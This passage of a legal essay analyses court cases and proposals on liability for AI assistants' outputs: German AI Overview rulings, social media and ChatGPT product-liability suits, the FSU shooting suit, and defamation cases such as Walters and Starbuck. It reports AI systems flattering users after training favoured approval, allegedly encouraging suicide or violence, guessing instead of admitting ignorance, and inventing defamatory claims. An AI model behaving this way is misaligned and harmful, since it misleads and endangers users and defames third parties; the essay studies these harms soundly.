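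They also worried about a gap in the law. The publisher could not sue the people who wrote the linked pages over a connection none of them had drawn. If Google had to respond only to obvious violations, a victim of a less obvious falsehood would have nobody to sue.

The ruling is narrower in one respect than some reports suggest. The judges said that a duty to check a particular statement might arise only after a complaint, but they did not have to decide this because the publisher had complained twice. This kind of injunction also requires no proof of fault, so the ruling does not establish when Google would owe damages.

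The German ruling is also broader in how it treats paraphrase. Google pointed to real customer reviews that complained of unanswered messages and subscriptions that never arrived. The judges held that Google had made these complaints its own by making statements that did not appear word for word in the reviews, and that anonymous reviews did not prove the complaints true. By that reasoning, a German court could treat the repeated claim as the developer's own statement, even if an American court would attribute it to the news page.

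The judges also accepted that Google, as a foreign company, can invoke freedom of expression. They classified the remark about dubious practices as an opinion, which German law normally protects more than a statement of fact. But they gave the opinion little weight because it came from an algorithm and did not express any person's conviction. They also regarded the overview as mainly a business activity, and thought an opinion deserves less protection when it rests on false facts. Google was therefore fully responsible for the statement but had only a weak claim that it was Google's own expression.

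Four days later a Berlin court described the same feature differently. A perfume distributor had sued because Google's AI features named cheap imitations of its brands when users asked for them. In LG Berlin II (2026), the judges refused an injunction. They found that a reasonable user sees AI Overviews as a new format for search results and doesn't expect Google to create content of its own. They also found that the content depends on what third parties have published and that Google does not steer it.

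These findings conflict with the Munich court's, but the legal questions and the facts were different. The Berlin court had to decide whether Google had used the trademarks in its own commercial communication. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* (2026) reports that the court gave Google the limited liability of an indirect contributor, but the judgment did not go that far, because the distributor had expressly left aside what Google must do once it learns of a violation. The Berlin summaries repeated comparisons that sellers of imitations had made, while the Munich overview contained an invented connection. PPC Land (2026) describes an earlier Frankfurt decision that rejected a claim by surgeons because the overview was not false when read in full. The Frankfurt court accepted, however, that Google could be liable for a false overview.

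Google announced on June 12 that it would appeal the Munich ruling, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). Google said the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and not the way AI Overviews generally work. That may be a sensible argument on appeal, since much of the judgment depends on claims that no source had made, but it would not overcome the passage about customer reviews.

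### From quotation to invention

The table below orders outputs by how much of the damaging claim the model supplied. Its entries are predictions, and the German column assumes that the Munich reasoning survives.

| What the assistant does | Likely result under Section 230 | Likely result on the Munich reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Links to a page or quotes it word for word, naming the source | Immune | Liable only after notice of an obvious violation |
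| Summarizes one page accurately | Probably immune, though few courts have considered it | Probably the developer's own statement |
| Combines several pages into a claim that none of them makes | Probably not immune | The developer's own statement |
| Drops a qualification, so that an accusation becomes a fact | Not immune, if the court follows Kozinski's example | The developer's own statement |
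| Invents the claim | Almost certainly not immune | The developer's own statement |

Under American law, the hardest case is an answer that combines several pages. *O'Kroley* favors the developer, since Google's preview also created a false impression by putting true fragments together. But Google showed gaps between the fragments, while an assistant writes a grammatical sentence that asserts a connection between them. This is closer to deleting the word "not" from someone else's sentence.

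Quotations can also fall at different points on the scale. If the assistant puts quotation marks around words that the page doesn't contain, it has invented the quotation, however authentic it looks. If it reproduces a sentence from its training data without naming the source, someone else wrote the words, but the developer may be unable to show who.

The developer's immunity for the wrong dose depends on the same detail. If the assistant copied the figure from a careless website, the website provided it, and the developer has at least an argument for immunity. It has no such argument if the model changed a correct figure. The parent sees the same number in both cases, so the outcome may depend on whether the developer kept a record of the pages the assistant retrieved.

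## Can a chatbot's design be separated from what it says?

Plaintiffs can avoid some of this argument about authorship by suing over how a product works instead of over a sentence it produced. The judge in *Garcia* let most of the claims continue on roughly that basis. The approach suits a claim about a missing age check, because a company can add one without changing what its chatbot writes.

Other alleged defects appear only in an assistant's words, such as when it flatters users or encourages them to rely on it instead of their friends. An engineer's choice about training may cause this behavior, which makes it seem like a matter of design. But detecting the behavior requires reading the messages, and fixing it changes what the assistant tells people. In the long conversation, the user's family could call the assistant's tendency to agree a design defect. The developer would reply that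 the family is really objecting to the assistant's statement that asking for help is pointless, and that this statement is an opinion.

### The speed filter

The leading American case on this question is about Snapchat, a photo app. In 2017 three young men died in Wisconsin when their car ran off the road and hit a tree at more than 100 miles per hour. Shortly before the crash, one of them had opened Snapchat, which had a filter that displayed the user's current speed on a photo. Many users believed the app would reward them for passing 100. The parents of two of the men sued Snapchat's maker, Snap, for negligent design.

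In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not protect Snap. The court reasoned that a manufacturer's duty to design a reasonably safe product is different from a publisher's duties, and that Snap could have met the design duty without monitoring or altering users' posts. The parents' claim did not depend on anyone having sent the picture.

*Lemmon* is of limited help to people suing over assistants. The court was interpreting Section 230 and did not consider the First Amendment. The danger also came from the driving, which the filter allegedly encouraged and the picture only recorded, whereas any injury from an assistant's flattery comes from its words.

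### An endless feed in two courtrooms

Thousands of families and school districts have sued Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap, alleging that social media harms children. Many of the suits are in two coordinated proceedings in California, one state and one federal. The judges have disagreed about whether a platform is a product.

In October 2023 Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who handles the state cases, rejected the claims for strict product liability because she didn't think the platforms were products, but she allowed claims for negligence, which don't require a product. A month later Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who handles the federal cases, considered each function of a platform separately rather than classify the platform as a whole. She asked whether each function was more like a tangible object or more like ideas and expression. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product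 Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) contrasts her approach with that of another California judge, who dismissed a design claim because Facebook seemed "more akin to a service."

They also disagreed about endless feeds. Gonzalez Rogers held that Section 230 barred claims over them, because deciding how much of other people's material to show is part of publishing. Kuhl's *Ruling on Submitted Matter* (2025), in Los Angeles Superior Court, held that an endless feed could itself injure someone, even though it may also lead her to watch harmful videos. The ruling sent to trial the claims of a young woman known as K.G.M., who had testified that endless scrolling harmed her and that YouTube's autoplay contributed to her addiction. Kuhl also rejected the First Amendment defense, because the features affected users regardless of what the videos contained.

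It is fair to object that an endless feed does harm only in combination with material that people want to watch. But tort law often deals with harms that have several causes, and Kuhl noted that California courts don't grant immunity merely because the injury would not have happened without somebody else's content. K.G.M. had to show that the features were a substantial factor in her injury, which was a question for the jury.

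Her claim about warnings was easier to separate from the videos, because a large warning on the screen would not have removed or moved any of them. Her mother learned of the dangers from a television program, long after her daughter began using the apps, and said she would never have given her daughter a phone had she known earlier.

The highest court in Massachusetts also ruled against Meta on Section 230 in *Massachusetts v. Meta* (2026). The state had sued over features such as endless scrolling and notifications, and over Meta's assurances about safety. As in *Lemmon*, the court treated these as the company's conduct, not as the publication of anyone's posts.

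### Two verdicts and a settlement

K.G.M.'s case went to trial in Los Angeles in early 2026. TikTok and Snap had settled, which left Meta and YouTube as defendants. The jurors had to decide whether each company had been negligent in designing or operating its platform, whether it had failed to give adequate warning, and whether its negligence was a substantial factor in her injuries. Kuhl told them not to hold the companies responsible for the content of the posts and videos K.G.M. had seen.

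On March 25 the jury found both companies liable. It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70 percent ($4.2 million) and YouTube for 30 percent ($1.8 million). These are small sums for such companies, but thousands of similar cases were waiting. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues that California should now go further and treat platform features as products. K.G.M. won on negligence, so the verdict did not do this.

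The verdict shows that a jury can be asked to separate features from content, but not whether these jurors managed it. Juries don't explain their answers, and this one had heard a lot about what K.G.M. saw online.

A day earlier, a jury in Santa Fe had ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $375 million. That case concerned the sexual exploitation of children on Meta's platforms and what the company had told the public about safety. The jurors had to decide whether Meta had broken the state's unfair trade practices law, and how many times. The law allows a penalty of up to $5,000 for each violation, so they must have found at least 75,000. The judge would decide a separate claim that Meta had created a public nuisance.

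A company is responsible for misdescribing its product, so New Mexico, unlike K.G.M., did not have to separate design from content. State attorneys general have since brought similar claims against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight suits filed that October mainly accused the company of making unfounded claims about safety.

But in November 2026, after the verdicts, a California appeals court refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims against the platforms, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. A user who proves her own injury may therefore succeed where an institution that bears some of the cost does not.

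On August 26, 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion in a settlement with 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories, according to News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026). Engadget's headline put the maximum at $18 billion. ABC News' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026) reported that the settlement resolved a case in which the states accused Meta of designing addictive products for children, and that Meta also agreed to change Instagram and Facebook.

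The changes Meta agreed to in the settlement include time limits for teenagers, which it urged YouTube and TikTok to adopt too (Holt, 2026, *Meta will pay up to $18 billion to settle states' lawsuit*). Meta (2026) argued that every platform should take the same measures because teenagers move between dozens of apps a day. A time limit is a remedy that leaves content alone, since it applies regardless of what a teenager watches. But a settlement sets no precedent, and Meta's acceptance of the limit doesn't establish whether a court could have imposed it.

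### The ChatGPT cases in San Francisco

Lawyers from the social media cases have brought the same theory to assistants. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), issued by Judge Stephen Murphy in February, coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI from several California counties as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). OpenAI supported coordination, while the plaintiffs in two of the suits opposed it.

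The lawyers' motion describes eight of the cases. Five concern people aged 16 to 48 who died by suicide, and three concern people who say they suffered delusions or other psychological harm. All eight complaints blame GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* cautions that the motion is partisan, and no court has tested its account of what happened.

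The motion alleges that OpenAI released the model without reasonable safety testing or warnings, and that five features encouraged psychological dependence:

- a memory that stored intimate personal details from one conversation to the next
- human-like mannerisms that conveyed empathy
- heightened sycophancy, meaning a tendency to mirror and affirm the user's feelings
- a tendency to press the user to continue the conversation
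- availability at all hours, which could displace human relationships

Most of the plaintiffs claim strict product liability as well as negligence, so the court may have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI calls it "a software-based service" in its filings, National Law Review reports. In a father's suit over its own chatbot, Google argued more broadly in May 2026 that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suitable targets for product liability, according to a summary in Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

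No ruling on any of the alleged defects has been reported. The February order paused the cases until a trial judge could be assigned. A related federal suit, over a man who killed his mother and then himself, is going ahead separately. Judge Richard Seeborg, who wrote the rulings on Meta's advertising tools, ruled in April that the state litigation did not justify dismissing or pausing it, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). In October plaintiffs' lawyers filed four more suits in San Francisco, which they expected to be added to the coordinated proceeding.

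The social media rulings will only partly help these plaintiffs. Kuhl and the Ninth Circuit separated features from content mainly because of Section 230. ChatGPT wrote the messages in these cases, so the plaintiffs have less need for the distinction to get past that statute. They may still need it because of the First Amendment and *Winter*, which held that ideas and expression are not products.

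The distinction will also be harder to explain to a jury. Kuhl could tell jurors to disregard the videos because other people had made them, while the endless feed was the platforms' own work. A judge can't sensibly tell jurors to disregard ChatGPT's messages when the messages are the main evidence of flattery. The judge could instead tell them to consider the messages only as evidence of how the system behaves. That instruction makes sense if the complaint is that the model agreed with everything, but less so if one message did most of the harm.

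### A flattering update and its cause

The case for calling flattery a design problem is stronger if a developer can increase or reduce it, and OpenAI did both within a week. On April 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably eager to please. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that the model had validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and reinforced their negative emotions. OpenAI first changed the system prompt to limit the damage, then began restoring the previous version on April 28.

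OpenAI traced the problem to a change in training. It had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to help decide which answers the training should favor. People tend to reward answers that agree with them, and the new score weakened the influence of the main one, which had been limiting flattery.

A simplified version of the arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose the total score is

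score = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

where w is the weight that engineers give to users' approval. Suppose also that an honest answer rates 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one rates 0.5 and 0.9. (These numbers are invented, and OpenAI combined more than two signals.) If w is 0.2, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.58. If w is 0.6, the flattering answer wins by 0.74 to 0.62. The two tie when w is about 0.43. Raising one number past that point makes training favor flattery on every subject, although nobody has written a sentence or chosen an opinion.

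This is good evidence for the plaintiffs that flattery can be a matter of design. It also answers part of Google's argument, because a company can control a tendency without knowing what any particular output will be. The National Law Review article suggests that the usual tests for a design defect may not fit language models. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in 2025 that developers don't know precisely why a model chooses certain words over others. But Amodei was describing individual choices. OpenAI couldn't have explained why its model praised a particular user's plan, but it identified a change in training that had made praise more common and reversed it.

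The episode also bears on what OpenAI knew before the release. Its tests had looked good, and a small group of users had seemed to like the update. Some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery in its release process and went ahead. A lawyer could ask why OpenAI had tested for so many other things but not for flattery.

But the withdrawn update was available for only a few days, and it can't explain most of the injuries alleged in San Francisco. Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose parents brought the first case, died two weeks before its release. Several others died that summer, after OpenAI had restored the older version. Their families would have to prove that the restored version was also too flattering and that a feasible alternative would probably have prevented the deaths.

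The timing also affects how the evidence can be used. Courts generally don't let plaintiffs prove negligence by pointing to repairs a company made after the accident, because companies might then hesitate to make them. California allows such evidence in strict liability cases. For the people who died that summer, however, the withdrawal came before the injury, so it is evidence that OpenAI had notice of the problem, not a later repair.

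### Models that guess and models that don't

Comparisons between companies offer another kind of evidence. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks them factual questions and records whether each answers correctly, answers wrongly or declines. It then looks only at the questions a model did not get right and calculates how often the model guessed instead of admitting that it didn't know. Ignoring partly correct answers, the calculation is

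guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + questions declined)

The results from autumn 2026 differed enormously:

| Model | Developer | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | OpenAI | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | Anthropic | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | Google | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |

Artificial Analysis published the figure for Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) and the others in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). The figures are most relevant to the cases of the fraud accusation and the wrong dose, in which an assistant may state something it doesn't know. A lawyer for the roofer could argue that frequent guessing is avoidable, because a leading company had already built a model that usually declines to guess. An instruction to admit ignorance also doesn't favor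 one opinion over another.

That argument is persuasive but incomplete, because a model with a low guessing rate can still have a high error rate. Suppose one model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59 percent of the other 100, giving 59 wrong answers. Another answers only 400 correctly and guesses wrongly on 11 percent of the other 600, giving 66 wrong answers. The second model has a lower guessing rate but makes more errors because there are more questions it can't answer correctly. A court would need both the guessing rate and the error rate, and preferably the error rate on the kind of question at issue.

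It would also need to know the drawbacks of the safer behavior. A model that declines more questions may withhold answers that would have been right, and a parent with a sick child may turn to a worse source. The settings in the table also differ, so the comparison isn't controlled. Google may have trained its models in ways that OpenAI could not copy without losing something OpenAI's users value. A competitor's product can help show that a design is feasible, but the plaintiff still has to connect that design to the product that caused the injury.

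The best comparison would change only one thing in the same model, so these cases may depend on what courts make developers disclose. Even then, the change might not have prevented the particular mistake. A model that declines to answer when it is uncertain will still give a wrong dose if it has high confidence in that dose. A low guessing rate is also not evidence about the long conversation, because a model can be accurate about facts and still agree that life is hopeless.

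### A question for sorting the defects

Kuhl's test, whether a feature does harm regardless of content, is too strict for assistants. It would exclude flattery, because flattery is a kind of content. A more useful test is whether someone could describe and fix the defect without naming a viewpoint, meaning an opinion that the assistant must express or avoid.

One way to apply the question is to tell an assistant that rent control helps tenants and ask whether that's right, then start a new conversation, say that rent control hurts tenants, and ask again. If the assistant agrees both times, its answer depends on the user and not on the evidence. A tester could repeat this with a thousand subjects and count how often the answer reverses. Frequent reversals are a defect whatever one thinks about rent control, and a rule limiting them would still let the developer decide what its assistant says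 about each subject.

The table applies the question to the features that the San Francisco plaintiffs complain about. The fixes are only illustrations.

| Alleged defect | Possible fix | Does it name a viewpoint? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of intimate details | Turn memory off for minors | No | Memory also lets an assistant recall a user's allergy or an earlier crisis |
| Availability at all hours | Time limits or enforced breaks | No | A distressed user may have nobody else to talk to at night |
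| Pressing the user to continue | No unprompted invitations to keep talking | No | A follow-up question can be a hook or a sensible request for detail |
| Human-like mannerisms | No claims to be human or to have feelings for the user | Mostly not | Whether a model has feelings is itself disputed |
| Flattery | Less weight on users' approval in training | No, if testers measure it by reversing the user's opinion | The fix works only by changing what the assistant says |

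The question sorts most of these defects sensibly and explains why a missing age check is an easy case. But a developer could object that flattery is an editorial choice. A company might believe that people need encouragement and train its assistant to give it, just as a magazine might decide to publish only favorable reviews. The objection is reasonable if the company really made that choice. OpenAI would have trouble making it, because it withdrew the flattering update and called the result unintended.

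Another objection is that a law can violate the First Amendment without favoring a viewpoint. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court reviewed an Arizona town's sign rules, which let political signs be larger and stay up longer than signs directing people to a church service. The town had taken no side on religion or politics, but the Court applied strict scrutiny and struck the rules down because they treated signs differently according to their subject. A law that forbade assistants to discuss death with teenagers would have the same problem, even though it names no viewpoint. Requiring assistants to turn off memory wouldn't, because the rule would apply to every subject.

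The question works better as a first step than as a constitutional test. If a claim about a chatbot's design can't be separated from what the chatbot says, the court should expect a serious First Amendment dispute. Even if it can, the court still has to ask whether the fix singles out a subject and whether it suppresses much harmless speech.

### The Florida State University shooting

A Florida lawsuit shows how some claims can pass and others fail on the same facts. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University in Tallahassee. The accused, a student there, has pleaded not guilty to murder. The widow of one of the men killed sued OpenAI in federal court in 2026, alleging that the accused had used ChatGPT while planning the attack. *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026) reports that a survivor filed another suit in August.

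The widow alleges that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone that the police might need to investigate "a specific plan for imminent harm to the public," according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. This alleged defect is easy to separate from what ChatGPT says, because OpenAI could add the alert without changing any of ChatGPT's answers. The alert would also respond to danger regardless of anyone's politics. The First Amendment defense is therefore at its weakest here, though a system that reads private conversations and reports some of them raises concerns about privacy and about mistakenly reporting users who are only writing fiction.

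She also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting. This is a complaint about what it said, because encouragement to commit murder is a message and nobody can describe the defect without mentioning it. Her allegation that ChatGPT helped with the planning falls between a complaint about design and one about speech. Factual answers about a campus express no viewpoint, and most people who ask for them are harmless. The alleged fault is that the system failed to connect those requests with the rest of the conversation.

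OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case in September 2026, arguing that it had no way of knowing about the gunman's plan and no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Neither argument depends on whether ChatGPT's answers are speech. The parties also disagree about the First Amendment. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the widow told the court in October that OpenAI could not use it to shield its conduct.

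Her choice of the word "conduct" follows *Lemmon* and fits the claim about the missing alarm well. OpenAI has a better speech argument against the claim about encouragement, but it would still have to explain why the Constitution protects a message that would expose a human accomplice to prosecution. If the judge reaches the issue, it would be most sensible to consider the claims separately. Treating the whole suit as a matter of speech would give OpenAI a defense to a claim about an alarm, and treating it all as a matter of design would ignore what the widow says ChatGPT told the accused.

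### When the harm is an idea

One of the suits filed in San Francisco in October 2026 is a much harder test of whether a chatbot's design can be separated from what it says. Tech Justice Law (2026), which brought the suit with another firm, says that Mathias Habib, a healthy 15-year-old, died by suicide after three months of conversations with ChatGPT. The complaint alleges that the chatbot led him, unprompted, into philosophical discussions that convinced him life was suffering.

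The idea that life is suffering is old and respectable. Schopenhauer defended a version of it, and a similar statement is central to Buddhism. A rule that forbade an assistant to express it would clearly single out a viewpoint. Reversing the user's opinion to see whether the model's answer changes wouldn't reveal the problem either, because a model that told everyone life was suffering would give the same answer both times.

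The family's lawyers can describe the defect in other ways, since they also allege that ChatGPT raised the subject first, that its safeguards were too weak, and that its maker designed it to maximize engagement. A system that detected a teenager returning to the same dark subject for weeks, and then brought in a parent or counselor, would not have to take a position on Schopenhauer. The boy's father asks why the company lets its product talk to children at all, which suggests an age limit. An age limit would not single out any viewpoint, but it would also keep other 15-year-olds from asking about harmless subjects such as algebra.

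These descriptions are legitimate, but lawyers may learn to recite them whatever the real complaint is. To check, a judge can suppose that the company had installed the proposed feature and the conversation had gone exactly as before. If the plaintiff would still call the product defective, the complaint is at least partly about the idea the chatbot expressed.

A lawsuit over words can still succeed. Several of the coordinated suits rely on a California statute that makes it a crime to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide. Courts in other states have disagreed about how far such laws can go. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a state ban on assisting suicide but struck down the bans on advising or encouraging it. The court found that those two bans covered too much speech. In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), the highest court in Massachusetts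 upheld the manslaughter conviction of a young woman who had pressured her boyfriend to kill himself. It reasoned that the state had punished her for recklessly causing a death, not for holding a view about suicide.

*Carter* offers the family in the long conversation a way to sue over the messages themselves, without claiming that pessimism is a defect. They could argue that the assistant knew from two months of messages that this user was in danger and kept encouraging him anyway. The claim that it "knew" is difficult to support, because Carter understood what she was urging her boyfriend to do, whereas no person at the developer had read the conversation. The California statute also requires the encouragement to be deliberate.

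## What counts as fault when an assistant defames someone?

Defamation law lets the roofer sue over the sentence itself, so he doesn't have to find a design defect that he can describe without mentioning its words.

Defamation is the clearest test of what it means to call an output speech, because the law treats the output as a statement, gives the company the constitutional protections a newspaper would have, and still lets the injured person win. Most of those protections concern fault, which depends on what the publisher knew or should have known. Such protections are hard to apply when no employee knew the sentence existed.

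### Four elements and a missing author

A plaintiff generally has to prove a false statement of fact, publication, fault and harm. Whether someone has a criminal conviction is plainly a matter of fact. But a reasonable reader must also take the statement as fact in context, and a developer can argue that its warnings are part of that context.

Publication means that someone other than the plaintiff received the statement. A newspaper's circulation usually proves this, but an assistant answers one person in private and may never use the same words again. If a plaintiff asks the assistant about himself and nobody else sees the answer, he has no claim based on that answer. He needs a witness, such as a customer, who received the defamatory statement, or developer records showing that someone else did.

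Fault is the hardest element to apply to an AI assistant. A public figure must prove actual malice, and when the defendant is a company, the plaintiff must show that the people responsible for the publication had that state of mind. At a newspaper those people are the reporter and the editor, but an AI developer may have nobody in an equivalent role. Negligence is easier to prove because it concerns how carefully the company behaved, and a company can be careless about a class of statements without knowing about any one of them.

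Harm can be hard to trace because a homeowner who decides against a roofer seldom explains why. Some states presume harm from certain accusations, but the First Amendment limits that presumption on matters of public concern.

### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarize a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a fictitious summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled from the foundation. Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of a Georgia trial court ruled for the company. The ruling rested on three independent grounds, according to *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026).

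The judge first held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. OpenAI warned users repeatedly that ChatGPT makes mistakes. According to AEI, a think tank, ChatGPT also told Riehl that it couldn't open the link he had given it and had no information about the period when the complaint was filed. Riehl sat on the foundation's board and knew from experience that ChatGPT invents things. He established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

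The second ground was fault. According to the ABA Journal, Walters's lawyer argued that "a prudent man" would not release a system that makes up false statements about people. Cason answered that a publisher isn't negligent merely because it knows it can make a mistake. Otherwise, she reasoned, anyone operating a large language model would be liable for every error, however careful they were. She also noted that Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done.

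Walters was also a public figure, with 1.2 million listeners for each quarter-hour of his program, so he needed to prove actual malice. He argued that the warnings proved it. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* quotes his claim that it was hard to imagine a defendant showing "more awareness that it was circulating false information." Cason relied instead on unrebutted testimony from OpenAI's expert that the company's efforts to reduce errors led the industry.

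Finally, Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damages. He couldn't get punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction, and presumed damages would have required actual malice.

Cason was right to reject the argument that OpenAI's warnings about errors showed actual malice. Actual malice concerns a particular statement, and a company can know that some of its answers are wrong without knowing which ones. Her reasoning on negligence leaves room for later plaintiffs, because Walters lost partly for lack of evidence. A plaintiff with an expert witness could point to competing models that guess far less often. The Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* criticizes Walters for suing at all, but also identifies a problem with judging OpenAI by industry practice. It says a company as large as OpenAI "essentially sets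 its own industry standard," while smaller rivals may struggle to meet it.

### Starbuck v. Google

Unlike Walters, the filmmaker and activist Robby Starbuck had complained repeatedly. In December 2023 he announced on X that Google's chatbot Bard was falsely linking him to a white supremacist. A Google employee corresponded with him for two months, then wrote that she had been unable to help and had resigned. He wrote to Google's legal department on July 31 and August 12, 2025.

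He sued that October over 22 outputs, all dated after those letters. According to his complaint, Google's AI tools had shown people statements that he had been accused of raping a minor, had taken part in the January 6 Capitol riot, and had shot a man in the leg. Google did not contend that any of this was true. On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*.

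Google argued that Starbuck had not said who received the statements or under what circumstances. He had mentioned his children, his colleagues and two unnamed people who asked him about the accusations. He also relied on output from Google's AI stating that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google pointed out that Starbuck wanted the court to believe this output while complaining that the AI constantly got facts about him wrong. Adams replied that she couldn't assume the AI's output was always false.

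The AI had also told Starbuck that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Google said that he must have prompted it to say so. Adams declined to assume that either. She also declined to dismiss, before there was any evidence, the possibility that the AI could inspect its own programming and report on it accurately, "sensational as that theory may be."

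These admissions are probably very weak evidence. A model whose output included a made-up shooting can also produce a false user count, and its description of its own design is generated text too. Google's records should show which users received which outputs.

The letters to the legal department are much better evidence. Google objected that Starbuck had not revealed their contents and had sent them to lawyers instead of engineers. Adams thought the letters might have identified the same falsehoods, and that the right people might have read them and done nothing. She noted that few precedents explain who within a company is responsible for an AI's statements, and she would not rule out the legal department. Starbuck will eventually have to prove all of this by clear and convincing evidence. Letters written before the 22 outputs could have identified their falsehoods only if the AI was already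 making the same claims.

Adams also rejected Google's objection about damages. Google wanted her to apply the law of Tennessee, Starbuck's home state, which doesn't presume harm. She found that his alleged fear of an attack on his family would count as emotional distress under Tennessee law, so she didn't need to choose between the two states' laws.

The case survived Google's motion to dismiss in large part because of Delaware's pleading standard, which requires only that success be conceivable. That is closer to possible than to probable and easier to meet than the federal test. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) calls the state's rules unusually permissive. Google had also assumed, for purposes of this motion, that AI output can be defamatory, so Adams took no position on that question. She left the effect of Google's disclaimers for later because she had no evidence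 of which users had seen them. According to his brief in *Mark Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), Walters also survived a motion to dismiss, in January 2024, but he lost sixteen months later.

### Plaintiffs with customers and dates

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, may have the best evidence of harm. In late 2024 its sales staff noticed that customers were canceling contracts. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, some said they had learned from Google that Wolf River had settled a suit by the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued Wolf River. The attorney general had sued several other solar companies, according to Mealey's *Google Removes Defamation Action Targeting AI Overview* (2025).

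Wolf River sued in state court in March 2025, and Google moved the case to federal court that summer. No ruling on the merits appears to have followed. Wolf River's customers could prove that they read the statement, believed it and took their business away, while Walters's case lacked all three elements. If the court treats Wolf River as a private figure, the company will have to prove only negligence.

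James Keene, whose work for the FBI inspired the television series *Black Bird*, is suing Google in federal court in Illinois. In September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin let part of his case proceed. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes the amended complaint he filed the next month. Keene says that Google's AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence in May 2025, that he complained within days, and that Google privately apologized. He alleges that on June 15, 2026, an overview again described him as serving life without parole.

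None of these four plaintiffs has won damages, and no American court appears to have awarded any over a statement that an assistant generated.

### Liability after notice

Volokh, in *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, suggests a way to find fault without a human author. He concedes that a company is very unlikely to know, when it designs a model, which people the model will defame. But once a victim writes to the company to explain why a statement is false, someone there knows it is false. If the company then lets its software keep making the statement, it acts with knowledge or reckless disregard, and even a public figure can sue.

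Under Volokh's "notice-and-blocking" proposal, the company would leave the model unchanged and add a filter that checks each answer against a list of assertions the company has learned are false. The company would have to take reasonable steps to block those assertions, but if it did, it would not be liable for knowing defamation even if the model later produced a variant that the filter missed. Volokh says the company should be at least as liable as a bookshop that has learned one of its books is libelous, because the company built the program that produces the falsehood.

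The proposal also fits assistants better than old newspaper articles. Volokh (2021) found in *The Duty Not to Continue Distributing Your Own Libels* that courts had not settled whether writers must correct an online article after learning that it is false. An assistant composes the accusation again for each new reader, so the company publishes a new statement after being warned.

### Careless design

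Notifying the developer can't prevent losses from customers who have already read the fraud accusation. A private person such as the roofer could try to recover those losses by proving that the developer designed its system carelessly. Volokh treats this as a negligence claim, modeled on design-defect claims in product law, and suggests several precautions developers could take.

Volokh, in *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, would consider requiring an assistant to check that a quotation exists before attributing it to anyone. If that proved impossible, the developer could stop the model from using quotation marks outside fiction, since they make an invented quotation look authentic. He also proposes that an assistant automatically recheck any answer that seems to accuse someone of misconduct. When he asked ChatGPT to name law professors convicted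 of crimes, it said one had faced plagiarism allegations, then withdrew the claim when he asked for more detail. An automatic recheck could have caught the error before he saw it.

Volokh noted in 2023 that OpenAI's hundred-page report on GPT-4 discussed many harms but never mentioned libel or reputation. OpenAI now acknowledges the risk in its rules, so a lawyer would next ask what the company did about it.

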